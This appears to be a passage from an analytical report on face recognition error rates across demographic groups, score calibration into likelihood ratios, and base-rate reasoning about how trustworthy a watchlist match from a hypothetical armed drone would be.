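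A group can face most of the risk of false matches even when it is a minority of the gallery. In a hypothetical example from NIST, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and comparing two different women produces a false match 100 times as often as comparing two different men. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then 18% for women and 0.8% for men.

Grother and colleagues found some highly accurate search algorithms whose false positive rates showed no detectable difference between groups.

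### Tests of British police systems

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, has tested several police systems using images of the same 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras. It searches for the volunteers among about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white people of each sex.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, and without a threshold the software ranked the right person first in 99.91% of searches. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

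People aged 42 and over had the lowest false positive identification rate (FPIR), at 0.1%, although NIST finds more false matches among the elderly. This difference may be partly because three-quarters of the photographs in the gallery showed people aged 40 or younger.

This software was worse at telling Black faces apart than white faces, so giving each group its own threshold would not have made both error rates equal. At a threshold of 0.80, it missed 1.3% of white people and falsely matched 0.04%. At a stricter threshold of 0.85, it missed 3.2% of Black people and falsely matched 0.6%. Changing the threshold for Black people would have reduced one of these errors but increased the other.

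Police search this database of some 19 million custody photographs about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office says that trained staff check every result, and that it has bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told about the bias earlier.

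Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women and differences between racial groups. The software was also old, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes clear improvements in Cognitec's later versions.

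NPL has also tested live recognition, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. According to Computer Weekly, NPL's 2023 test of NEC's NeoFace found significantly more false positives for Black people at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. At a stricter threshold, about one passer-by in 6,000 would falsely match a watchlist of 10,000 images.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used street video from London and Cardiff, in which each volunteer walked past police cameras about ten times. With all 180,000 custody photographs as the watchlist and a threshold of 45, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 3.5% for Black people, 0.7% for Asian people and 0.1% for white people.

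At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the system produced seven false alerts, from three people. NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups and judged the system equitable at that setting, but seven alerts are too few to show that the groups face equal risks.

The group averages imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven alerts. This suggests that false matches do not occur at random on each pass. A bystander who resembles someone on the list may trigger repeated alerts, which would be poor evidence that the match is right.

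Misses followed a different pattern. At 55, the system recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men on the watchlist, but NPL could not rule out chance as the cause of this difference. Recognition varied slightly more between filming days, from 84% to 93%. More Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest rate, so conditions that day contributed to the apparent difference between groups.

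### Relative and absolute gaps

If a system makes errors on 2% of men and 4% of women, the absolute gap is two percentage points and the relative gap is a factor of two. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they do in NPL's results for Cognitec.

| Threshold | FPIR, white people | FPIR, Black people | Absolute gap (percentage points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 51.0% | 39.4 | 4 times |
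| 0.75 | 2.4% | 23.7% | 21.3 | 10 times |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 5.5% | 5.5 | about 140 times |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6 | undefined |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | none observed |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 greatly reduced false matches for Black people, but the relative gap between groups grew from a factor of 4 to about 140. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed 13% of the Black people it should have found, compared with 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

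The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, argued from NIST's 2019 results that the absolute rates are small. Only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in US mugshots. One algorithm that NIST used as an example had rates of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women.

NIST replies that such rates grow with the size of the gallery. If everyone on the drone's watchlist of 500 came from the same group as the person searched for, even the lower rate of 0.025% would give an FPIR of 12%.

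NPL's verdict on Corsight also depends on the size of the watchlist. NPL treats a difference between groups as serious if the worst-affected group has more than one false alert in 1,000 passes. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women is 2.7 in 1,000 with a watchlist of 18,000, which is above that limit, and 0.27 in 1,000 with a watchlist of 1,800, which is below it, even though the relative gap between groups is the same.

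A bystander's danger depends on the absolute error rate. The relative gap between groups shows how far a supplier's average error rate may be from the rate for the people actually in front of the camera. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a large relative gap in good photographs may persist or widen in harder conditions, where errors are common enough for the gap to matter.

Better technology has not reliably closed the relative gap in error rates between groups. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive algorithms from eight leading companies. Gaps by region, sex and age had shrunk for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing and grown for SenseTime, while results for the other four were mixed.

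### How large the racial gap is

Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the company sees error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. That is far below factors of 23 or 358, and there are several reasons to treat these larger numbers with care.

The narrowest groups contain the least data, and dividing one noisy estimate by another amplifies the noise. The factor of 358 also appears to compare the worst of 50 groups with the best, which tends to exaggerate the difference because chance partly determines which groups have the highest and lowest rates. NPL's factor of 140 is even less reliable, because a rate of 0.04% in a test with 3,914 searches can represent only one or two false positives.

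Labelling errors that put one person under two names can also inflate the gap between groups, because a correct match then counts as false. These errors may be more common in some countries' records. Cameras and lighting also differ between countries.

These problems probably do not explain most of the gap. Bad labels and unusual cameras would affect every algorithm that NIST runs on the same photographs, yet the false match rate it estimated for West African women was about 60 times the European rate with one algorithm and only four times with another. NPL used different photographs and recorded ethnicity differently, and it also found more false matches among Black people.

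Klare's figure is harder to assess because it comes from a private conversation and the Federation of American Scientists gives no test conditions for it. It could be right for one company's product and customers. The evidence supports a real gap in error rates, but its size ranges from small to very large depending on the algorithm, the threshold and the groups compared, so no single ratio applies to face recognition as a whole.

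### When the images are also poor

Critics have faulted NIST for using photographs that are much better than those from real surveillance. NIST answers that false match rates differ between groups even in good photographs. Poor photographs may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says that researchers have not yet fully characterised the effect. The Federation of American Scientists reports some evidence that group differences grow as recognition becomes harder.

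NPL's street video is the closest of these tests to surveillance, and it shows that a large gap can occur there. We cannot tell whether the street conditions widened the gap, because NPL used a different algorithm in its test on good photographs. The volunteers also walked towards fixed cameras on bright, sunny days. At dusk, under-exposure could plausibly raise miss rates for people with dark skin, but we can infer little from that about how often a stranger would match somebody on the list.

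### When most of the people watched belong to a high-risk group

A drone may operate in a place where nearly everyone, including the wanted men, belongs to a group with a high false match rate. Suppose the developer set the drone's threshold using photographs of Eastern Europeans, so that about one in 2,000 people from that group who are not on the watchlist would falsely match someone on it. If the local group's false match rate is 23 times higher, about one in 87 would. Among 10,000 such passers-by, the system would falsely match about 114 instead of five.

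The operators would get more false alerts than they expected from the supplier's figures, and they might not recognise these alerts as false. Because they would be watching only one group, they would not see a gap between groups.

If the watchlist consists of young men, the risk of a false match falls mainly on men who share their origin and approximate age. An elderly woman is unlikely to match any of them, even if she belongs to the group with the highest FMR in NIST's table. The largest ratios between groups would therefore not apply to everyone in view.

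The choice of whom to watch can affect who is falsely matched more than the algorithm's bias does. NPL estimated the makeup of the top false candidates in Cognitec searches at a threshold of 0.70. When it searched for equal numbers from each group, Black women made up 37% of these candidates and white men 4%. When it weighted the searches to match police arrests, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%. An algorithm with identical error rates for every group would still produce all its false matches in one community if the cameras watched only that community.

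NIST recommends testing the system before and during use, and setting the threshold for the group with the highest FPIR, which means accepting more misses. Doing this for the drone would require many photographs of local people whose identities were already known, preferably taken under similar conditions.

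## Turning a similarity score into a probability

A similarity score is not a probability, so testers have to calibrate it. They run the software on pairs of images whose identities they already know, count how often each score occurs, and fit a rule that converts scores into probabilities. The calibration has succeeded if the stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies, so that 99% of the claims given a probability of 99% are true.

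Much of the work on calibrating face comparisons comes from forensic science, because courts want to know how strong the evidence is. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes a move from verdicts such as "it is a match" towards likelihood ratios.

### From known pairs to a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio (LR) of a score *s* is

LR(s) = p(s | same person) / p(s | different people).

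In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) explains that a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 should mean that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show different people. The probability that the man in the yard is X depends on both the LR and how probable it was that he was X before anyone saw the score.

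The table shows an invented test with 10,000 pairs of each kind. The last column comes from a fitted curve, explained below.

| Score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | LR from the counts | LR from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 200 | 9,000 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 2 to 3 | 800 | 900 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 3 to 4 | 3,000 | 90 | 33 | 32 |
| 4 to 5 | 4,000 | 10 | 400 | 1,170 |
| 5 to 6 | 2,000 | 0 | undefined | 43,000 |

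The drone's score of 4.5 has a likelihood ratio of 400 according to the counts. That figure is based on only ten different-person pairs, and no such pair scored above 5.

The result also depends on how closely the people in the different-person pairs resemble each other. Norman and colleagues varied how closely the wrong faces in a line-up resembled the right one. FaceNet, an older network, was 75.5% accurate with the closest look-alikes and 94.9% accurate with less similar faces. Geradts found that 7% to 9% of computer-generated look-alike pairs received a likelihood ratio above 100. A man in a wanted man's yard may well be his brother, and a curve fitted on random strangers would overstate the evidence that he is the wanted man.

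### Logistic calibration

Logistic calibration assumes that the logarithm of the LR rises in a straight line with the score:

ln LR(s) = a + b·s.

The tester labels every pair as "same" or "different", and a computer finds the values of *a* and *b* that make those labels most probable. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the fitted odds are the LR. Otherwise, the tester divides the odds by the ratio of same-person to different-person pairs to get the LR.

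Fitting the table above, with each pair placed at the middle of its band, gives *a* = −9.18 and *b* = 3.61. For a score of 4.5,

ln LR = −9.18 + 3.61 × 4.5 = 7.065,

so the LR is about 1,170. That is nearly three times the value from the counts. The 10,900 pairs with scores below 3 largely determine the line, and the ten false pairs between 4 and 5 hardly affect it. Above 5 the curve gives an LR of 43,000, although the test contained only 10,000 different-person pairs and none of them scored that high.

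### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the straight line and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The tester sorts the pairs by score, gives each same-person pair a 1 and each different-person pair a 0, and averages neighbours wherever the values fall instead of rising. Here are ten invented pairs:

| Score | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
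|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After averaging | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The 1 at 2.8 comes before two 0s, so all three take their average, 1/3. The 0 at 4.1 comes after two 1s, so those three become 2/3. A fitted probability of 2/3 means odds of two to one. The test has five pairs of each kind, so the likelihood ratio is also 2.

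At a score of 4.5, the fitted probability is 1 and the likelihood ratio (LR) is infinite, based on only two same-person pairs. More data would raise the score at which the LR becomes infinite, but the highest scores would still get an infinite LR unless a different-person pair were among them.

One remedy is to limit the LR. Geradts uses logistic regression with ELUB, a method that sets upper and lower bounds to keep the LR within what the test data can support. The choice of curve still matters within those bounds. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) used simulated fingerprints to show that one score can have quite different LRs under different plausible assumptions, a problem that applies to any kind of comparison.

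### Measuring calibration

Three measures are common, and lower is better for all of them.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of pairs that match. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a same-person pair and 0 otherwise. It reflects both calibration and how well the system separates the two kinds of pair.

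Forensic scientists use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which according to *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* began in speaker recognition:

Cllr = ½ [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs ].

Perfect evidence gives a Cllr of 0. A system that always reports an LR of 1, which provides no information, has a Cllr of 1, and a system that misleads more than it informs has a Cllr above 1.

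### Why good averages can hide a bad extreme

The invented logistic curve understates the risk of error for scores between 4 and 5. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, its LR of 1,170 means an error rate of 0.09%, but the actual rate in that band is 10 in 4,010, or 0.25%. An operator who fires only at high scores would therefore be wrong almost three times as often as the curve implies, and none of the three measures would show this.

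ECE does not reveal that the curve understates the error rate at scores above 4, because the bins are wide. With 15 equal-width bins, a common choice, the last bin holds every predicted probability above 93.3%, which here includes all scores above 3. The average predicted probability in that bin is 98.92%, and the true share of matches is 98.90%. The curve slightly overstates the error rate between 3 and 4, which almost cancels the understatement above 4.

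Replacing the curve's LR of 1,170 with the correct 400 would change the Brier score by less than one part in a million. The score differs little between stated probabilities of 99.75% and 99.91%, although the second implies about a third as many errors.

Cllr penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The penalty is 10.2 for a false match with an LR of 1,170 and 19.9 for one with an LR of a million, against 1 for a neutral LR. But Cllr is an average. The invented curve has a Cllr of 0.19, and correcting the band between 4 and 5 would lower it by only 0.0003. One false match with an LR of a million among 10,000 different-person pairs adds only 0.001.

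Anyone testing a system for lethal decisions therefore has to report the errors at the highest scores separately, and needs enough pairs of images of different people that some of them score that high.

### When the curve comes from better images

Blur changes both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio (LR). Suppose that on poor video only 600 of the 10,000 same-person pairs score between 3 and 4, while the number of different-person pairs in that band rises to 300. The LR for that band is then 2. Operators using the curve from clear images would take it to be about 32 and treat weak evidence as fairly strong.

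Photographs of two different people can score higher when both are of poor quality. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Computer assists NFI experts in comparing faces in photographs* (2022) reports that the institute's software gave high scores to pairs of poor photographs because both were blurred, badly lit or taken from an odd angle. The drone would be exposed to this risk if a watchlist portrait came from old surveillance video.

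Same-person scores can also fall, and a fixed threshold then misses nearly everybody. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) tested a threshold of 0.495 that had been set on undegraded images. On one set of degraded images, it accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of the people who were in the gallery, though the few names it returned were all correct.

### Calibrating separately by image quality

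Ruifrok, Vergeer and Rodrigues (2022), in *From facial images of different quality to score based LR*, compare an image with low-quality photographs of other people and use the resulting scores to calculate its Confusion Score. A high value means that the software has trouble distinguishing the face from strangers' faces. They then calibrate with images that have similar Confusion Scores, so a blurred probe gets a calibration curve made from blurred images. This gave better likelihood ratios than one curve for all the data.

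*Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation* compared a naive calibration of face scores with calibrations based on quality and on facial features. *Face comparison in forensics* (2024), a University of Amsterdam thesis, found the quality-based and feature-based calibrations more effective than the naive one.

Geradts added the quality of both images to the logistic regression. On simulated video, this lowered the Cllr of one open-source network from 0.44 to 0.26. Cllr is an average, so this large improvement doesn't show whether the highest LRs became more accurate.

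Matching calibration images on attributes such as pose and expression may work better than matching them on quality. In *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues (2024) calibrated with random images, images of similar quality, and images that shared such attributes, and the last gave the lowest Cllr. They tested the methods on a 2015 proficiency test for forensic examiners, in which the examiners had a Cllr of about 0.46. The best automated combination reached 0.13, while ArcFace came close to 1 and was practically useless. The test had only 17 comparisons, and the researchers tried many combinations on it, so 0.13 is probably too optimistic.

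Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues also sharpened the images with CodeFormer, restoration software that adds plausible detail. This raised the measured quality but made the likelihood ratios worse. A system that picks its curve by measured quality could therefore apply a curve meant for clear photographs to a sharpened face.

The main obstacle is getting enough suitable data. *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023) notes that calibration needs a substantial amount of material that resembles the case in quality and demographic group.

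Synthetic faces might fill part of the gap. Geradts fitted a curve on generated faces made to look like security-camera stills and applied it to real surveillance images of 130 people. The curve reached a Cllr of 0.020, almost as good as the 0.018 of a curve fitted on the real images. This worked only after T-norm, which adjusts each score by the average and spread of the same probe's scores against 600 other faces. A variant that used only the 100 highest of those scores was unsafe, giving 4% to 7% of different-person pairs an LR above 1. Geradts chose the successful combination after trying several and says that it needs confirmation. The cameras were also at most 4.2 metres from the faces, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on images from a drone.

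The choice of calibration images can also introduce errors that go unnoticed. A commercial system that Geradts tested with its default settings found no face in 22% of the images, and the faces it missed were mostly small ones in stills and video. A calibration curve fitted only to the remaining images would describe an easier task than the real one.

### One curve for different groups

If pairs of strangers in one group tend to have higher similarity scores, a shared curve gives that group likelihood ratios that are too high. Geradts measured this with 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. On security-camera stills and video, the shared curve overstated the likelihood ratio for South and Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and understated it for European ones. The most overstated and most understated groups differed by a factor of about five. For the worst-affected groups,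 the likelihood ratio was about twice what it should have been.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because it was roughly half as large with a second image generator. Tests on real faces support its direction. On BFW, a set of 800 people in four ethnic groups, the shared curve gave LRs that were too high for Indian faces and too low for white faces, with errors similar to or larger than those for synthetic faces. On RFW, whose images are cleaner, the gap was about a third as large, and LRs for Asian faces were slightly too low instead of too high.

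Adjusting for image quality greatly lowered Cllr but left this gap unchanged, so correcting for quality does not also correct for group.

Geradts found that fitting a separate curve for each group did not improve the overall Cllr. This approach also requires identifying the person's group, which can be hard to do from a photograph. When Geradts used a classifier to assign people in a set of news photographs to groups, it was right only 54% of the time. If nearly everyone in view came from one population, the drone's operators could avoid this difficulty by using a single curve fitted on local people.

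### Adaptive Calibration

*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) presents a method that needs no group labels, either to fit the calibration curve or to use it. An embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where faces that share broad features tend to lie near one another. The same similarity score can correspond to different match probabilities in different parts of that space. In one example, an ordinary curve overestimated the probability that Asian pairs matched and underestimated it for Caucasian pairs.

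Adaptive Calibration therefore uses two inputs, the cosine similarity *s* of the two embeddings and their midpoint *m* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2, which shows where in the space the pair lies. The simplest version, AC-Linear, is a logistic regression on both:

p = σ(w·m + v·s + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Training on known pairs sets *w*, *v* and *b*. Because *m* also affects the probability, a pair with a lower similarity score can get a higher probability than a pair with a higher score. AC-Density starts with an ordinary logistic curve and adds a correction based on the score, the midpoint and the distance to the 20 nearest midpoints in the training data. AC-MLP uses a small neural network instead.

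Brown and Russell tested the method on RFW (24,000 pairs in four ethnic groups), BFW (hundreds of thousands of pairs, divided by ethnicity and sex) and LFW (6,000 pairs of news photographs). Their main results cover three recognition networks on each dataset, and the table averages these nine results for the worst-served group. AUROC is the chance that a random same-person pair ranks above a random different-person pair, so higher is better.

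| Method | Needs group labels in use | Worst-group AUROC | Worst-group Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-Linear | no | 0.953 | 0.067 |
| AC-Density | no | 0.956 | 0.069 |
| AC-MLP | no | 0.927 | 0.095 |
| FairCal | no | 0.948 | 0.073 |
| Oracle | yes | 0.947 | 0.076 |
| GST | yes | 0.940 | 0.080 |

FairCal divides the embedding space into 100 clusters and fits a curve in each. Oracle fits a curve for each true group, and GST gives each group its own threshold. DemoNorm, another method that uses group labels, rescales the scores by group. Its AUROC was also 0.940, but it does not produce probabilities directly.

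The two simpler versions of Adaptive Calibration did better on average than the methods that were given everyone's group label. AC-Linear improved the ranking for every group in five of the nine cases, so it did not generally help one group at another's expense. Labels still helped on BFW, where worst-group AUROC averaged 0.966 for Oracle and 0.952 for AC-Density. The LFW averages deserve less weight because the group labels there come from FairFace, which Geradts also used to train the unreliable classifier.

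The gains are less reliable at strict thresholds. With the MagFace network on RFW, AC-Density raised the worst-group AUROC from 0.941 to 0.959. But at a false match rate of one in 1,000, the lowest share of same-person pairs accepted in any group fell from 44.5% to 39.0%. AC-Linear raised that share in seven of the nine cases. Brown and Russell caution that each test round on RFW had only 1,200 different-person pairs per ethnic group, so such a result depends on about one false match.

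Calibrating without labels still requires data about every group. When Brown and Russell discarded 95% of the African pairs used for calibration, both AC-Linear and AC-Density did worse on African faces than an ordinary logistic curve. Their Brier scores were 0.077 and 0.088, compared with 0.075 for the logistic curve. AC-Linear had scored 0.066 with all the pairs. The system would not warn users that its probabilities had become less reliable for a group with little calibration data.

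In the main tests, the same person may also appear in both the fitting and test data, although the pairs differ. None of the three datasets resembles drone video, so we don't know how the method would perform on it.

### Thresholds that don't travel

To set a threshold that gives 1% false alarms, an owner needs to know the upper end of the scores for pairs of different people, which varies with the people, the images and the gallery. For a watchlist of 500, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1% corresponds to a false match rate of about one in 50,000 if the comparisons are independent. The table shows results at that threshold under different conditions.

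| Change after setting the threshold | Resulting FPIR |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Strangers match three times as often | 3% |
| Watchlist grows to 5,000 | 9.6% |
| Both | 26% |

A factor of three is modest compared with what Geradts found on the BFW dataset. With one threshold for everyone, the false match rate was ten times as high for Indian faces as for white faces.

A calibrated probability does not avoid the problem, because the calibration curve comes from the same kind of test data as the threshold. *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024), an international standard for estimating false match rates, is of little help because it excludes one-to-many searches.

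NIST made threshold calibration, the ability to hit a chosen FPIR, one of the goals of its latest video evaluation. The slides by Hom and colleagues report no result for it, and in May 2026 NIST's web page for the evaluation still linked to no final report. The miss rates at an FPIR of 1% do not measure calibration, because NIST set the threshold on the test footage itself. The drone's operators would have to set theirs in advance.

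## What a match is worth once everyone searched is counted

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a match supports the claim that the man in the yard is X. The probability of that claim also depends on how many other people the system searched and could have matched by mistake. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior is the probability that the identity claim is true before considering the match, and the posterior is the probability after considering it. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1.

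### One wanted man among 10,000 people

Suppose the drone's software searches the faces of 10,000 people against a watchlist of 500 names, and one of those people is on the list. The system has a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1% and a miss rate of 32%, the figures from NIST's test of FarSight.

The system has a 68% chance of finding the listed man. It also raises an alarm for about 1% of the other 9,999 people, or about 100 false alarms. So about 1 in 148 alarms (0.68%) is correct.

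Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is

(1 − FNIR) / FPIR = 0.68 / 0.01 = 68.

The prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds are 68 to 9,999, or about 1 to 147. The alarm makes it far more likely that this man is on the list, but he is still almost certainly a bystander.

OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic science body, says that false alerts may outnumber correct ones even when a system performs well, because people on the watchlist may rarely be present. It objects to judging a system by its alerts alone, since that ignores everyone the system correctly did not flag. This is fair when assessing the whole system, which here gives the right result for about 99% of passers-by. But operators deciding whether to fire are responding to an alert, and more than 99% of alerts here are wrong.

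Matches from the same software can be far more trustworthy in one setting than in another. NIST points out that nearly everyone searched at an aircraft gate is in the gallery, while almost nobody searched against a watchlist is. It gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the system would produce about five false alarms a day. Even if one cheat came each day and the system never missed, about five in six alarms would be false. Casino staff can check an alarm by taking more photographs or looking at the visitor's car and companions.

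### What a 99% posterior would take

To be right 99% of the time, the alarm would need a likelihood ratio of 99 × 9,999, or about 990,000. Its actual ratio is 68, which is too low by a factor of about 14,600.

Finding more of the wanted men would hardly help, because even a system that missed none of them would have a likelihood ratio of only 100 at an FPIR of 1%. If the miss rate stayed at 32%, the FPIR would have to fall to about one in 1.5 million. For a list of 500 names, that requires an FMR of about one in 730 million, which is about 700 times stricter than NIST's standard setting for one-to-one comparison. A threshold that strict would also miss more of the wanted men.

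The figure of 68 is an average over all alarms. A score far above the threshold is stronger evidence than one that barely reaches it, but calibration tests contain very few pairs of strangers with such high scores, so a likelihood ratio near a million would usually be an extrapolation.

### The length of the watchlist

The gallery-size formula, FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, gives an FMR of about one in 50,000 for an FPIR of 1% and N = 500 names. The table keeps that FMR and the 32% miss rate fixed and changes only the number of names, which always include the wanted man's.

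| Names on the list | FPIR | False alarms among 9,999 people | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.2 | 77% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 10 | 6.3% |
| 500 | 1% | 100 | 0.68% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 956 | 0.07% |

Adding people to the list who are nowhere near the drone only adds false alarms. If operators know from another source that X is the only listed man in the area, they can ignore alarms for the other 499 names. An alarm for X is then right 77% of the time, as in the first row. This figure assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over the list and that nobody nearby is related to X.

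According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, the formula does not fit a "significant minority" of search algorithms, some of which keep FPIR constant as the gallery grows. With such an algorithm, cutting the gallery from 500 people to 50 might not reduce false alarms. The score can also depend on the whole gallery, so the same two pictures may score differently after someone edits it. A likelihood ratio measured with the old gallery may then be wrong.

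*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) notes another assumption, that the FMR is the same for everyone on the list. This assumption fails for relatives whatever the algorithm, because a listed man's brother is much more likely than a stranger to match him.

### Many frames of the same man

A camera may film the man in the yard for several seconds, and OSAC advises that live systems process between 5 and 20 frames a second. These frames should not be treated as independent evidence. Treating them that way would give four frames that each raised an alarm a combined likelihood ratio of 68⁴, or about 21 million, so less than a second of video would raise the probability from 0.01% to 99.95%.

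This multiplication is valid only if a stranger who sets off one alarm is no more likely than any other stranger to set off the next. In general, the second frame contributes

p(second alarm | first alarm, same person) / p(second alarm | first alarm, different people).

Suppose that after a first alarm, the wanted man sets off a second 95% of the time and a stranger does so 90% of the time. The second frame then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Together the two frames have a ratio of 72, not the 4,624 they would have if they were independent, and the probability that the man who set off both alarms is on the list rises from 0.68% to 0.71%.

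Those percentages are invented, but false matches tend to repeat, as they did in the National Physical Laboratory's street test. NIST finds that false matches occur mainly because faces are anatomically similar, even in pristine images. Two men who look alike in one frame will usually look alike in the next.

OSAC therefore measures error rates per person walking past, not per frame. It also recommends suppressing repeated alerts for the same person, though its reason is to avoid overloading the operators.

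More frames help when the problem is temporary, such as blur or a turned head. Some systems track a person through the scene and report the frame with the highest score. This may give the operator a better picture, but it also selects the frame in which a stranger looks most like someone on the list. A calibration curve fitted on single images would overstate the evidence from that score.

### More cameras and more traits

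A second camera running the same software makes most of the same errors as the first, because both process the same face with the same network. A different algorithm may remove some of these errors, but it may still fail to distinguish two men who really do look alike.

Gait and body shape seem more promising, since they are different traits. At an FPIR of 1%, FarSight's miss rates on footage with a usable face imply likelihood ratios of about 43 for a separate face alarm, 24 for gait and 17 for body shape. Their product is more than 17,000. But a brother may share all three traits, and strangers of the same age and sex may share some of them.

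The three measurements also come from the same video segment. Liu and colleagues found that the tracking method they started from often confused people when one passed in front of another, and they modified it to reduce the problem. If the tracker switches from X to the man beside him, the face, gait and body measurements can all be wrong at once.

### Searches that find lookalikes

With enough comparisons, nearly everyone falsely matches someone. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) reports that, at a false accept rate of 1%, 97% of the people in one dataset and 99.99% in another had at least one false match. About 350 independent comparisons per person at that rate would also give 97%, so the result need not mean that everyone has a close lookalike. At a rate of 0.1%, almost nobody in the first dataset had a false match, but 92% of people in the second still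 did.

A large search picks out the most similar stranger it can find, so comparing the two faces afterwards is unusually hard. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested this with 104 students. The students learned a man's face by sorting photographs, then looked for him in line-ups of six. In some line-ups the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger from a gallery of police photographs.

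| Gallery searched | Average similarity of the stranger | Students who picked the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 500 images | 0.18 | 8.2% |
| 5,000 images | 0.25 | 8.7% |
| About 24,000 images | 0.41 | 20.2% |

When the right man was in the line-up, about 55% of the students picked him. Picking the suspect therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 when the stranger came from the smallest gallery, and only 2.7 when he came from the largest. In the drone example, a ratio of 2.7 would raise the probability from 0.68% to about 1.8%. The ratios are rough because the experiment used only eight target faces, and not all of them appeared in every condition. Police galleries can also be far larger. The search in the case of Robert Williams, whom Michigan police wrongly arrested, covered 49 million photographs.

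### What independent corroboration requires

The operators can multiply the likelihood ratios of the alarm and a second piece of evidence only if the two are independent, both when the man is X and when he is not. This means that the alarm, whether correct or false, must not make the second piece of evidence more likely to point to X.

The second source must not fail for the same reason as the first. An iris comparison, for example, could separate two brothers whose faces match. In images from a festival for twins, NIST found no evidence that two commercial iris algorithms scored pairs of identical twins differently from pairs of unrelated people. But an iris comparison needs a much closer view of the eye than a distant drone would have.

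A phone known to belong to X could also count as evidence, since looking like X does not by itself make a bystander likely to be carrying X's phone. But the signal locates the phone, not its owner, and may not show which of several men in a yard is carrying it. If X lends his phone to his brother, the brother may match on both face and phone and be mistaken for X.

The corroboration also has to be strong. Raising the probability of a correct match in the 10,000-person example to 99% would require a likelihood ratio of about 14,600. A source that always recognised X would meet that only if it mistook no more than one stranger in 14,600 for him. Two sources could together provide the same support with ratios of about 121 each, provided they were independent of each other and of the alarm.

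Better face matching cannot help if the watchlist portrait shows the wrong person, because a good system will repeatedly match the portrait to that person. If there is a 2% chance that the portrait filed under X's name shows somebody else, face matching alone cannot make it more than about 98% probable that the person matched is X. Corroboration has to connect that person to X without relying on the portrait.

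Independent evidence can also count against a match. Police in Detroit arrested Porcha Woodruff after a face search returned an old booking photograph of her and the victim picked her from a line-up. Argueta and colleagues note that she was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, and that the victim did not mention a pregnancy when describing the culprit. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a line-up for a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

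### What earlier intelligence adds

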